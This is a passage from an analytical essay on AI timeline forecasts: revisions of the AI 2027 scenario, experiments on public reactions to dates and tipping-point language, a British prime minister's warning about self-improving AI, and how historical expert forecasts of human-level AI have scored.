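With further corrections, some prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and some the authors' own, the time-horizon median with Lifland's settings moved from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 percent to 30. The authors paid both critics $500 and called such changes normal in a young field, but the corrections roughly doubled the forecast wait, from 28 months to 55.

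titotal also objected to the shrinking doubling time, because many different curves fit the few measurements available. For Lifland's ten-year target, this assumption is worth about three years. The authors defended it on the grounds that an AI far better than people could finish any task a person can, however long, which makes its horizon infinite. Doubling at a constant rate never reaches infinity, so at some point the doublings must speed up. They also argued that the skills needed for long tasks overlap, so going from one year to two should be easier than going from one hour to two.

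The argument from infinity is sound if AI eventually far surpasses people, but it doesn't show when the speedup starts. The horizon could double at a steady rate until it reaches ten years, and only then start doubling faster. The argument about skills is more relevant to the dates, but it gives no reason to choose 10 percent rather than 3.

In titotal's view, a model with so little support should not guide anyone's life decisions. Lifland answered that people can't avoid relying on some view of AI's future. Someone starting law school, for example, is betting that a law degree will keep its value for decades. That is a good reason to make forecasts, but it doesn't show that any particular forecast is reliable.

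### Grading 2025

The scenario includes enough numbers to be partly checked. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) measured the pace of real progress relative to the scenario's, so 1 means on schedule and 0.5 means half as fast. OpenAI was worth $300 billion when the scenario came out and $500 billion in October 2025. The scenario had a company reach $500 billion in June, so the rise took six months instead of about two, roughly a third of the predicted pace.

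| | Scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, late 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| Company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

SWE-bench Verified tests whether AI can fix real software problems. AI 2027 predicted that the best score would rise 13 points from 72 percent, but it rose only 2.5. Participants in the AI Digest forecasting survey also overestimated progress on this benchmark.

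Averaging by category gave a pace between 58 and 66 percent, and the authors settled on about 65. The 15 individual predictions had a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84, but seven of them concerned computing power, which the authors did not want to dominate the result. Like Kurzweil, they were grading their own predictions, but they chose the less flattering average and published the underlying figures. They judged most of the story's unquantified claims to be on schedule, though they admitted some had already been true at publication.

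In the scenario, the intelligence explosion lasts all of 2027, from 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65 percent of the scenario's pace, it would last from 32 to 51 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors expected growth in computing power and staff to slow, so they moved their estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

This extrapolation depends heavily on how the predictions are averaged. At 58 percent of the pace, the explosion begins in April 2028, and at 84 percent it begins in May 2027. A constant pace is also an odd assumption for a scenario in which progress accelerates. If AI's contribution to research is growing, it is hard to predict the next eighteen months from the first nine, because slow and explosive growth look similar early on.

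### Four revisions in eleven months

| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | intelligence explosion (Kokotajlo), superhuman coder (Lifland) | 2028 | 2030 |
| December 2025 | automated coder | late 2029 | early 2032 |
| April 2026 | automated coder | mid-2028 | mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | automated coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | superhuman AI researcher | probably 2027 | probably 2027 |

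An automated coder is AI so useful that the leading company would rather dismiss its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. This is a slightly lower standard than the superhuman coder. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the old model, largely because it assumed AI would help less before that point.

In April 2026, the forecast dates moved earlier again. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) cites new METR measurements that led Kokotajlo to cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. Claude Opus 4.6 also impressed him enough that he lowered his estimate of the horizon required for an automated coder from three years to one.

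By August, the authors had lost some confidence in time horizons, because nobody knows which horizon corresponds to automated coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, preferred to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo put the speedup at 2, expected the amount above 1 to double every five months, and thought an automated coder would correspond to a speedup of 20. The amount above 1 would therefore have to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives May 2028. The fuller model gave similar dates whether they used programmers' speed, time horizons or company revenue. Kokotajlo found this encouraging, though the authors conceded that they might have unconsciously chosen inputs that confirmed their views.

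They also raised their estimate of real-world progress to between 70 and 90 percent of the scenario's pace. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) explains that they had dropped some older predictions, including those for the mid-2025 benchmarks. Some of the increase therefore comes from no longer counting the SWE-bench miss.

The largest change came on November 10, five days after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI alone had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, the chance of this had been below 4 percent even under Kokotajlo's settings. If nobody deliberately slowed development, all of the forecasters now expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, the point at which a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers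 without AI. In August, Lifland had still thought that his original 2030 date for a superhuman coder looked more accurate than the old model's December 2028.

The new methods gave dates from February 2027 to mid-2028. Several of them use the same METR estimates or Anthropic's own reports about its staff, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. For one estimate, the authors reused the model that had just failed, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's result. They published quickly, acknowledged possible errors, and could not say with confidence why the model had been wrong.

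Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50 percent, and worried that some people were overreacting. By November 27, Kokotajlo, in his conversation with Patel, described full automation of AI research in 2027 as only "slightly more likely than not". Ten months after newspapers had announced a delay, Croxton (2026), in *'I was seriously wrong'*, reported that superintelligence might arrive "as soon as next year".

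### The story's 2026 and the real one

The scenario's section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", held up well. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, was earning more than $2.5 billion a year by early February, nine months after its release.

In the section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", the Chinese government merges the country's AI projects and makes obtaining chips a priority. The authors had seen no sign of this by August, although Chinese models were about as far behind American ones as they had predicted. They also judged that Anthropic and OpenAI had not reached the level of security that OpenBrain has at that point in the story. Their biggest numerical error concerned public attention to AI, which did not rise at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

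The original model's central path has AI completing three-week software tasks 80 percent of the time by the end of 2026. In May, the Forecasting Research Institute's figures included an AI model that could complete tasks of about three hours at the same success rate. To reach three working weeks by the end of December, the task length would have to double about every six weeks, far faster than the four-month doubling time Kokotajlo estimated in April.

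AI may be speeding up research sooner than in the scenario. In the scenario, AI makes software research 1.9 times as fast by the end of 2026. If better software accounts for half of all AI progress, as Lifland and Jurkovic roughly assumed for 2024, overall progress would be 1.45 times as fast. The November estimate of 1.7 is well above this, and the authors put it five months ahead of schedule.

That lead depends on which models METR counts. When METR includes other companies' models, its estimate of the overall pace falls to 1.4. AI accounts for 80 percent of that acceleration, so the AI-driven pace is only about 1.3, which is behind the story. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or other companies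 may tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

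## Experiments on how the public responds to dates and to tipping-point language

When researchers gave Americans different years for the arrival of transformative AI, the year made little difference to how much people worried or what they wanted governments to do. Yet *AI 2027* has a year in its title, and newspapers reported changes in its team's forecasts.

### Telling people 2026, 2030 or 2060

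In March 2024, the political scientists Baobao Zhang, who had also led the 2019 survey of AI researchers, and Anil Menon randomly assigned 2,440 American adults to four groups. Three groups read a text in which experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace many kinds of workers, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses. The text gave the year as 2026, 2030 or 2060, depending on the group. The fourth group was the control and received no date.

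Everyone then estimated when machines would take over their own job and other people's, and said how confident they were. They also rated how much they worried about losing work and how strongly they supported policies such as limits on automation, money for retraining and a universal basic income (a regular payment from the government to everybody).

According to the article's abstract, reproduced in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), shorter timelines generally did not increase concern about job loss or support for these policies. As a group, people who read one of the three texts were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their policy preferences did not differ from the control group's.

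UC Merced's news release, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), is less consistent. It first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious, but later says that only the 2060 text significantly raised worry about job loss. The abstract is the better guide, because if nearer dates had worried people more, the most distant date should not have had the clearest effect.

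The 2060 result also doesn't show that a distant date worries people more than a near one. If the groups were equal in size, each had 610 people, and a group had to differ from the control group by about 0.11 standard deviations (a measure of how widely individual answers vary) for the difference to be significant. Suppose the 2060 text raised worry by 0.12 standard deviations and the 2026 text by 0.10. Only the first effect would be significant, although the two are almost the same. Combining the three groups lowers the threshold to about 0.09, so an effect too small to be significant in one group can be significant in all three together.

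### Why a nearer date may not feel nearer

Menon and Zhang drew on construal level theory, a psychological theory that people tend to think about distant events in abstract terms and near ones in concrete terms. For example, someone moving house in five years might think about a new life, while someone moving next week thinks about packing. Besides time, distance can mean how far away an event is, how different the people affected are from oneself, or how unlikely the event seems. If the theory is right, job losses in 2026 should feel more real than job losses in 2060, and people should worry more about them and ask for more help.

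The experiment counts against using near dates to mobilise the public, but it is a weaker test of the theory. UC Merced reports that the texts had no meaningful effect on when people expected job losses. Someone who reads that AI could take over in 2026, and still expects to be at work in 2045, has not come to see the event as close. A stronger test would need a message that changed people's expected dates, so that researchers could check whether their worry changed too.

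Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more believable than a claim of imminent disruption. Suppose a reader would worry at 8 on a scale of 10 if sure of the 2026 date, and at 4 if sure of the 2060 date, but gives the first forecast a 20 percent chance of being right and the second a 50 percent chance. Multiplying each worry by its chance gives 1.6 for 2026 and 2.0 for 2060, so the nearer date produces less worry even though it would be twice as frightening if certain. The experiment did not test how credible people found the forecasts, so this explanation remains a guess.

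The public's expectations make the guess plausible. *When Will AI Transform Society?* (Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza, 2025) reports a survey of 1,026 Swedes on whether and when they expected six developments in AI. They placed AGI more than 20 years away. In the 2022 survey, AI researchers themselves gave HLMI an even chance of arriving by 2060. Readers in late 2026 have seen far more capable systems than readers in March 2024 had, and may find a near date easier to accept.

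Even a believable date might not change what people want from government. Menon and Zhang link their result to a larger body of research, which finds that making a risk feel closer does not necessarily increase support for policies to address it. A worried person may doubt that retraining works, or object to a basic income on principle. Outside experiments, public opinion about AI has also changed slowly, and forecasters in 2025 overestimated how much concern would grow.

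### Warnings of catastrophe and worry about present harms

Another complaint about books such as *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes, such as biased decisions and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) call this the distraction hypothesis in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. They tested it at the University of Zurich in three online experiments with 10,800 people between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 American participants, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans.

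Three groups of participants read five news headlines, each with an opening paragraph. One group saw only warnings of catastrophe, another only present harms, and the third only benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that no group's headlines would be more lurid than another's. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how large the impact would be if they happened.

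The table shows how people who read about catastrophe differed from the control group. The P-value is the chance of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. They also adjusted the P-values for the number of tests, because 69 tests of effects that don't exist would produce three or four "significant" results at the usual 5 percent level.

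| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause catastrophe | 1 | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
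| | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines increased worry about catastrophe, as a warning should. The rise of 0.28 on a five-point scale is the same average change as if 28 people in every hundred had moved up by one point. Five of the six figures for present harms are also positive, but they should have been negative if worry about catastrophe had crowded out other worries.

The exception is the second experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower. Critics fear this pattern, but after adjustment the difference narrowly misses significance at the 5 percent level, and it did not recur in the third experiment. The published figures for the third experiment imply a 95 percent range of about −0.2 to +0.4, which is consistent with a slight distraction effect on perceived impact but not with a drop as large as 0.42.

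In the third experiment, all four groups rated present harms as more likely than catastrophe and thought AI was more capable of causing them. They rated the impact of the two about the same, which is odd because catastrophe includes the end of humanity. Some people may not have taken the question literally.

These results answer the distraction hypothesis only for individual readers, shortly after they read five headlines. Critics also worry about editors, legislators and research funders, who have limited space, time and money. A newspaper that runs a story about extinction on its front page has less room there for one about a biased hiring tool, even if every reader can worry about both.

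### An hour with the author of a popular book

Reading five headlines is much less exposure than reading a book. In March 2026, Nate Soares presented *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to about 180 people at Harvard, and the audience answered the same questions before and after. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of the 89 people whose two surveys could be matched. Soares spoke for 13 minutes, Greg Kestin of Harvard's physics department put counterarguments to him for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for 13 minutes.

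The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or something similarly severe rose from 50 to 70 percent. The jump was this large partly because people chose among seven ranges, and the median answer moved from "40–60%" to "60–80%". The mean rose much less, from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Of the 89 people, 29 raised their estimate, six lowered it and 54 did not change it.

Newcomers changed their estimates the most. Among the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject, nine raised their estimate, none lowered it, and the average rise was 12 points. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimate, and two lowered it.

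Kestin and Soares write that the event produced these changes, but without a control group they can't show how much of the rise came from the arguments. People who have just heard a speaker may give the answer the speaker seems to want, even anonymously, and those who disliked the talk may have skipped the second survey. Soares was also the speaker and co-wrote the book. The Harvard audience was unusual too, with a starting median ten times the 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. However, they were also told to assume that AI companies would proceed largely unimpeded. Before the talk, 93 percent already agreed that the risk of extinction should be a global priority, so that figure had little room to rise, and it was 96 percent afterwards.

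The pattern among newcomers is worth testing in a proper experiment, because most readers of a popular book on AI are newcomers. People who don't change their views after reading a paragraph with a date may still do so after an hour of argument.

### A straight line and a curve

Most tests of tipping-point language come from research on climate change. Kopp and colleagues cite an online experiment that researchers ran in Germany in the summer of 2020. After removing careless answers, the researchers had 381 participants in four groups. One group read that warming would bring continuous change and watched an animated graph on which temperature rose in a straight line. Another read that the climate would change abruptly once warming passed certain thresholds, called tipping points, and watched a line that curved upwards. A third read only basic facts about climate change, and a fourth read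 nothing.

People who saw the curve rated abrupt changes in the climate as more likely than those who saw the straight line did (5.6 versus 4.8 on a seven-point scale, a gap of about half a standard deviation). But the groups did not differ in how serious a risk they thought climate change was, how catastrophic or controllable they expected it to be, or how bad they felt about it. For perceived risk, the data were about 80 times as probable if the groups were the same as if they differed by an amount the analysis treated as plausible.

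Both forecasts did affect one kind of behaviour. Participants could win a €50 voucher and promise part of it to an environmental group. Those who had seen a graph, whether straight or curved, promised about €7 more than those who had read nothing. A definite forecast may encourage people to act, but in this case including tipping points did not increase the effect.

Participants were already alarmed about the climate, so their worry had little room to grow. They were mostly women and mostly university-educated. The text gave no estimate of when a tipping point might arrive and no example of what might tip, and the curve resembled an exponential, which has no tipping point. The experiment tested the phrase together with a description of sudden change and a picture of steady acceleration, so it can't show what effect the phrase had by itself.

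### Three minutes of reading in Norway

Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, used a longer text and a larger sample. In late 2022, they asked 851 Norwegian adults how concerned they were about climate change, gave them a text that took two or three minutes to read, and asked again. Half read about climate tipping points, including abrupt and irreversible change and how tipping in one system can trigger it in another. The other half read about climate change in general.

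Before the experiment, just over half of participants said they had no real familiarity with tipping points, and only 13 percent could give a correct example or feature. The feature participants mentioned most often was that the change is hard to reverse, while few mentioned its speed.

After the reading, the tipping-point group was more concerned than the other group by 0.14 standard deviations (95 percent interval 0.00 to 0.27). If people from the two groups were paired at random, the one who had read about tipping points would be more concerned in about 54 percent of pairs, compared with 50 percent if the groups did not differ.

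Even that overstates the effect. The test results that Nadeau and colleagues report for the first round of questions imply that the groups already differed by about 0.06 standard deviations before reading anything. When the researchers adjusted for earlier answers, the gap shrank to 0.08 but remained statistically significant. Much of the change came from people who moved from agreeing that they were concerned to completely agreeing.

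This result is consistent with the German one. The German experiment had about 95 people in each group, so a difference between two groups had to be about 0.28 standard deviations to be statistically significant. It therefore had little chance of detecting an effect of 0.08. Together, the two experiments suggest that a short text about tipping points raises concern very little or not at all.

Nadeau and colleagues think the readers did not learn enough. They also suggest that permanence may frighten people more than speed does, and the German text had stressed speed. If so, an author who wants to alarm readers would do better to explain why a change can't be undone than to describe how suddenly it will come.

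### Doubts about humanity's response

Some researchers worry that tipping points make people feel helpless. In *Public perceptions of climate tipping points*, Bellamy (2023) surveyed a representative sample of 1,773 Britons and asked how well humanity would respond to climate change in general and to tipping points. This was not an experiment, since the same people answered both questions and Bellamy did not vary what they read.

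| Humanity's response will be | Climate change in general | Climate tipping points |
|---|---|---|
| fairly to extremely effective | 28.8% | 20.0% |
| fairly to extremely ineffective | 46.1% | 49.2% |
| don't know | 10.7% | 15.7% |

People were clearly less confident about tipping points. The share who expected an effective response fell by nearly nine points, while the share who expected failure rose by only three and the share who answered "don't know" rose by five. "Don't know" is a reasonable answer from people who have just met an unfamiliar idea, and a quarter of respondents had not heard of any of the ten tipping points in the survey. Bellamy takes the drop in confidence as support for earlier findings that the subject breeds fatalism, but neither answering "don't know" nor expecting a weaker response to a harder problem is fatalism.

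Majorities of respondents still supported all six kinds of response that Bellamy described, from 83 percent for energy efficiency to 56 percent for reflecting sunlight away from the Earth. The German experiment, which unlike Bellamy's study varied what people read, also found no loss of confidence that people can do something about the climate.

Bellamy mentions an older study that may be more relevant to a scenario such as *AI 2027*. It surveyed 404 people who went to see *The Day After Tomorrow*, a 2004 disaster film in which an Atlantic current shuts down. The film raised their concern about climate change but made them think abrupt changes were less likely and further away. Apparently, a vivid story can make people worry more about a subject while making the event it depicts seem like fiction.

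### The case against the phrase

Climate scientists took up the phrase "tipping point" because they wanted people to act. According to Kopp and colleagues, the climatologist James Hansen told a state regulator that even one coal plant in Iowa could push ice sheets past a tipping point, and that blocking the plant might be a tipping point for policy.

Kopp and colleagues argue that the urgency does not lead to action. They accept that fear attracts attention and clicks, but they think people prepare for threats that seem fairly certain and close, and climate tipping points are uncertain, global and hard to recognise while they are happening. Democracies usually change policy after an event that everybody recognises as a crisis, when experts already have a remedy to offer. On this view, a bad coastal flood does more to prepare a country for melting ice sheets than a warning about them.

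They also worry about false precision. Governments at the 2015 Paris climate conference agreed to try to limit warming to 1.5 °C. This is a political target, but people now speak of "the 1.5 °C tipping point". If the world passes 1.5 °C and nothing dramatic happens, the public may trust the next warning less. An AI forecast that names a year carries a similar risk if the year passes without the predicted event.

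They think a tipping point is useful to a government only when it comes with a list of actions officials would take if, and only if, they knew it was near. They recommend dropping the label in most cases and stating whether a change is abrupt, whether it is irreversible and whether it reinforces itself.

There is less evidence for this than the title of their article suggests. Kopp and colleagues present the claims about fear and "doomism" as hypotheses for others to test. Their direct evidence comes from Bellamy's survey and the German experiment, and they concede that the experiment's results are equivocal. It found neither the benefits that supporters of the phrase expect nor the helplessness that critics expect.

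In 2008, Timothy Lenton and colleagues had warned that smooth projections of climate change could lull society into a false sense of security. Other supporters of tipping-point language hoped it would teach people that a slow change can suddenly speed up. The German result supports this hope, since participants did come to see abrupt change as more likely. The phrase and the curve worked as ways to explain how a system behaves, and their failure to make people more afraid matters only to those who wanted that effect.

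### From ice sheets to AI

None of the AI experiments described above varied the phrase "tipping point". Menon and Zhang varied the year, and Hoes and Gilardi varied the kind of danger. The climate experiments compared whole texts and graphs, so they did not isolate the phrase's effect either.

A direct test would give two groups a passage about AI that improves AI, with the same year and dangers but one difference in wording. One group would read that progress will "pass a tipping point", and the other that it will "become much faster". Researchers would then ask people how sudden they expect the change to be, whether they think anyone could reverse it, how worried they are and which policies they support. If the effect were as small as the adjusted one in Norway, the experiment would need about 2,450 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. In total, that is twice as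 many people as Menon and Zhang had.

One lesson from the climate research probably does apply to AI. People can accept that a change will be sudden without becoming more worried about it, so survey questions about whether they expect sudden change can't replace questions about how worried they are, or vice versa.

The size of the effects is less likely to carry over to AI. Most of the Germans had firm views on climate change after decades of news about it, while many people are still forming an opinion on AI. Five headlines were enough to change people's views of whether AI could cause a catastrophe, which suggests that beliefs about AI can still change. Another difference is that a few companies decide whether to let AI build the next AI, whereas no one decides whether an ice sheet melts. Telling people that a tipping point is near could make them demand that those companies stop, or could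 persuade them that it is already too late, and the climate studies give little help in predicting which.

### A prime minister's tipping point

Politicians are using tipping-point language without waiting for research on how the public responds to it. On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, warned a committee of MPs about AI that improves itself. In his statement in the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), he says that "the world is approaching a dangerous tipping point". But ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) quotes him as telling the MPs, "We're at the tipping point where it could tip into" a technology that does significant harm. The two versions differ on whether the world has reached the tipping point, and neither gives a year.

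The written version comes close to the strict sense of the term. The Prime Minister's Office describes a moment when people play little or no part in developing AI, which "would be a tipping point" because AI could then improve itself in ways that people might not understand or control. This describes a kind of threshold with a feedback loop, and hints that the change may be irreversible. But it doesn't explain why progress would take off at that threshold, and even fully automated research could slow down. Burnham's threshold marks the loss of human direction, which would be serious even without runaway progress.

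The spoken version is looser. A technology "could tip" into harm because criminals misuse it or because companies are careless, and neither requires a self-sustaining process.

Burnham attached proposals to his warning. He wants countries to agree that people must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, that developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly, that independent experts must be able to check developers' work, and that AI must be kept out of the hands of bad actors. He hopes the G20 group of large economies will sign a compact at its summit in November 2027. Talk of a tipping point adds urgency to these measures, but most would be worth having whether or not one is near, so the warning does not pass the test that Kopp and colleagues set for a useful one.

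Self (2026), in *Burnham*, quotes the letter behind the speech, in which the government's AI Security Institute described itself as "highly uncertain". The institute warned that clear evidence of a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun. If so, self-improving AI has the same weakness that Kopp and colleagues find in climate tipping points, because nobody could identify the moment and call it a crisis.

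A cyberattack had just forced the Department for Work and Pensions to take some services offline, and Burnham told the MPs that the attackers had used AI tools. He ordered an investigation and a review of every department's defences, and the government promised an amendment to a bill already before Parliament. To address the tipping point, he announced a cabinet committee and a year of diplomacy. One hearing can't prove a theory, but Kopp and colleagues would expect this difference between responses to a concrete event and responses to an abstract threshold.

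## How survey and tournament forecasts have been scored

No current forecast of HLMI has resolved, but people have been predicting when human-level AI would arrive since the 1950s, and many of the predicted dates have passed. Researchers and professional forecasters have also predicted nearer events, such as the best AI score on a particular test at the end of a year, and many of those forecasts have resolved.

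### Early dates for human-level AI

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, said in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1960, he wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do", which critics often quote as a failed forecast of human-level AI. Muehlhauser (2016) checked the original texts for Open Philanthropy and found that the line was part of a more careful argument. Simon expected people to keep the jobs in which they had the greatest relative advantage, such as face-to-face service and work in rough, changeable surroundings. He was predicting what machines would be able to do, while HLMI also requires them to be cheaper than people. His prediction was still far too early, since no machine in 1980 could do most human work.

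Marvin Minsky, another founder, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. A 1970 article in Life magazine quoted him as expecting a machine with an average person's intelligence by 1978 at the latest, but he denied having said it. The article also gave Alan Turing's first name as Ronald and credited the robot it described with abilities it never had, which makes Minsky's denial easier to believe.

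I. J. Good, whose argument for an intelligence explosion Bostrom and Barrat took up, guessed in 1962 that the explosion would come in 1978. By 1970, his guess for an ultraintelligent machine was about 1994, give or take ten years. The predicted wait had grown from 16 years to 24.

These pioneers were not typical of their field. Michie (1973), in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence*, reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI. According to Muehlhauser, 27 percent expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent later. AI Impacts (2015) was unsure whether Michie ran the poll, and the respondents apparently did not say how confident they were.

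About three in five respondents to Michie's 1972 poll chose a period that has since ended. But the median answer was fifty years, or 2022, which is no more optimistic than many later surveys. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* adds that a well-known collection of old AI forecasts contains only eleven others from before 1980, so the early field's reputation for wild optimism rests on fewer people than answered this poll.

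### Ninety-five predictions

That collection comes from *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It contains 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 give a date for human-level AI. Armstrong, who later organised the audits of Kurzweil, converted each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when a forecaster gave a range.

Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34 percent) placed human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead, as did 13 of the 33 (39 percent) by journalists, writers and other non-experts. The 15 predictions that had already failed by 2012 showed much the same pattern. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that expertise had no detectable benefit. They also found little support for the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from dying, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the author's expected death.

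The similarity between experts' and non-experts' predictions is weaker evidence against the experts than it seems, because two groups can give the same spread of dates even if one understands the reasons for its dates better. The experts' disagreement is stronger evidence against them, since their dates were often fifty years apart and most of them had to be badly wrong. The sample is also narrow. According to Muehlhauser, about 70 percent of the predictions come from the earliest AI scientists, a close-knit group of futurists from the 1990s, or people whom one interviewer questioned in 2011 and 2012.

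Armstrong and Sotala also explain why we should expect experts to forecast AI badly. Psychologists have found that expert judgement is good when problems repeat, when they can be broken into parts and, above all, when experts soon learn whether they were right. People who forecast human-level AI get no such feedback. Managers can estimate technical progress fairly well when it is a matter of labour and money, which Armstrong and Sotala call "grind". Progress that depends on a new insight is much harder to date. Their example of something nobody could sensibly date was a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers.

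Credentials don't reliably show whose forecast to trust. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, compared the plan for the 1956 Dartmouth workshop that founded the field with the criticisms of Hubert Dreyfus, the philosopher who later refused to fill in Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire. Dreyfus turned out to be much closer to the truth, even though anyone choosing between them at the time should have trusted the Dartmouth scientists, who knew far more about computers.

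### Thirty-two milestones from 2016

The AI researchers who answered the 2016 survey also forecast when AI would achieve 32 narrower tasks, from folding laundry to winning at poker. By one count, AI had publicly achieved ten of them by February 2023, compared with about nine implied by the median forecasts.

The respondents named the years by which each task had a 10, 50 and 90 percent chance of being feasible. To compute a Brier score, one can round each forecast down to the highest of these probabilities whose year had arrived, or up to 10 percent if none had.

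| Chance by early 2023 | Milestones | Achieved | Squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 6 × 0.81 + 18 × 0.01 = 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 7 × 0.25 = 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Total | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Dividing 6.80 by 32 gives a score of 0.21, a little better than the 0.25 for answering 50 percent every time. The respondents would have scored worse if they had expected everything to take 1.5 times as long (0.26) or two-thirds as long (0.29), so they had the general pace about right.

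The researchers were less good at predicting which tasks would come first. A forecaster who expected nine successes and gave every task the same 28 percent chance would have scored 0.22. The researchers' knowledge of individual tasks barely improved on that score, although the rounding counts against them. Their ordering was still better than chance, since randomly shuffling their forecasts among the 32 tasks would give an average score of about 0.27.

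The verdicts are open to dispute. One task was to write simple sorting programs from only a specification and some examples. AI could write such programs by 2021, but it had trained on a great deal of human code, which may break the rule. Another task was to transcribe speech in a noisy room as well as a typical person. A third was to write a history essay that would earn a high mark at school, and the count lists this as not achieved even though ChatGPT was already out.

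Each of these had a 10 percent forecast, so changing one verdict moves the score by 0.025. The explanation of a computer's moves in a game, whose verdict also changed after readers objected, is a fourth such case. The score would be 0.14 if all four had failed and 0.24 if all four had succeeded. The argument about whether AI had beaten the best players of the video game StarCraft doesn't affect the score, because a 50 percent forecast earns 0.25 either way.

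The survey's definition of "feasible" makes its forecasts even harder to score. A task counted as feasible once one of the best-funded laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to. The researchers were confident that AI would soon beat people at the video game Angry Birds. AI had not done so by 2023, but few laboratories had any reason to try, so the forecast may have been right.

### The same questions in 2022

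Scott Alexander, who edited *AI 2027*, graded the survey separately with the help of three judges. The researchers' 2016 forecasts were too early on six milestones and too late on six others. Alexander writes in *Through a Glass Darkly* that he was ready to stand in awe of the researchers until the 2022 survey, which used the same questions with a new sample.

This time, the judges found that nine of the milestones had been reached, all earlier than the median answer. Eight of the nine fell outside the range that the researchers had considered 90 percent likely. Some had happened before the survey began. A program called Pluribus beat champion poker players in 2019, but the median respondent in 2022 expected AI to be good enough to win the World Series of Poker in 2027.

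If AI had already reached a milestone, respondents may have assumed the question was about something harder. That doesn't explain their forecasts for the five milestones that ChatGPT reached about three months after the survey closed. They had expected those to take between four and ten years. The order in which they expected AI to manage the tasks also had hardly any correlation (0.1 to 0.2) with the actual order.

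Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable instead of a date. If a task seems hard but possible, "about six years" sounds right in any year. The same reasoning looks brilliant in 2016 if the event happens in 2022, and foolish in 2022 if the event happens in 2023. The two surveys partly support this. In the six years between them, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later. It would not have moved if the researchers had kept to their dates, and it would have moved six years if they had kept to the same number of years away. Grace and colleagues likewise found that the predicted dates for 15 of the 18 tasks they compared with 2016 had moved later.

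So the good score from 2016 is weak evidence that the date for HLMI is accurate, because it covers forecasts of about five years and HLMI was then forecast to be 45 years away. The 32 tasks also amount to far fewer than 32 separate tests, because half of the ten successes came from one development, large language models. If large language models had arrived three years later, the same forecasts would have looked too optimistic.

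### Do professional forecasters do better?

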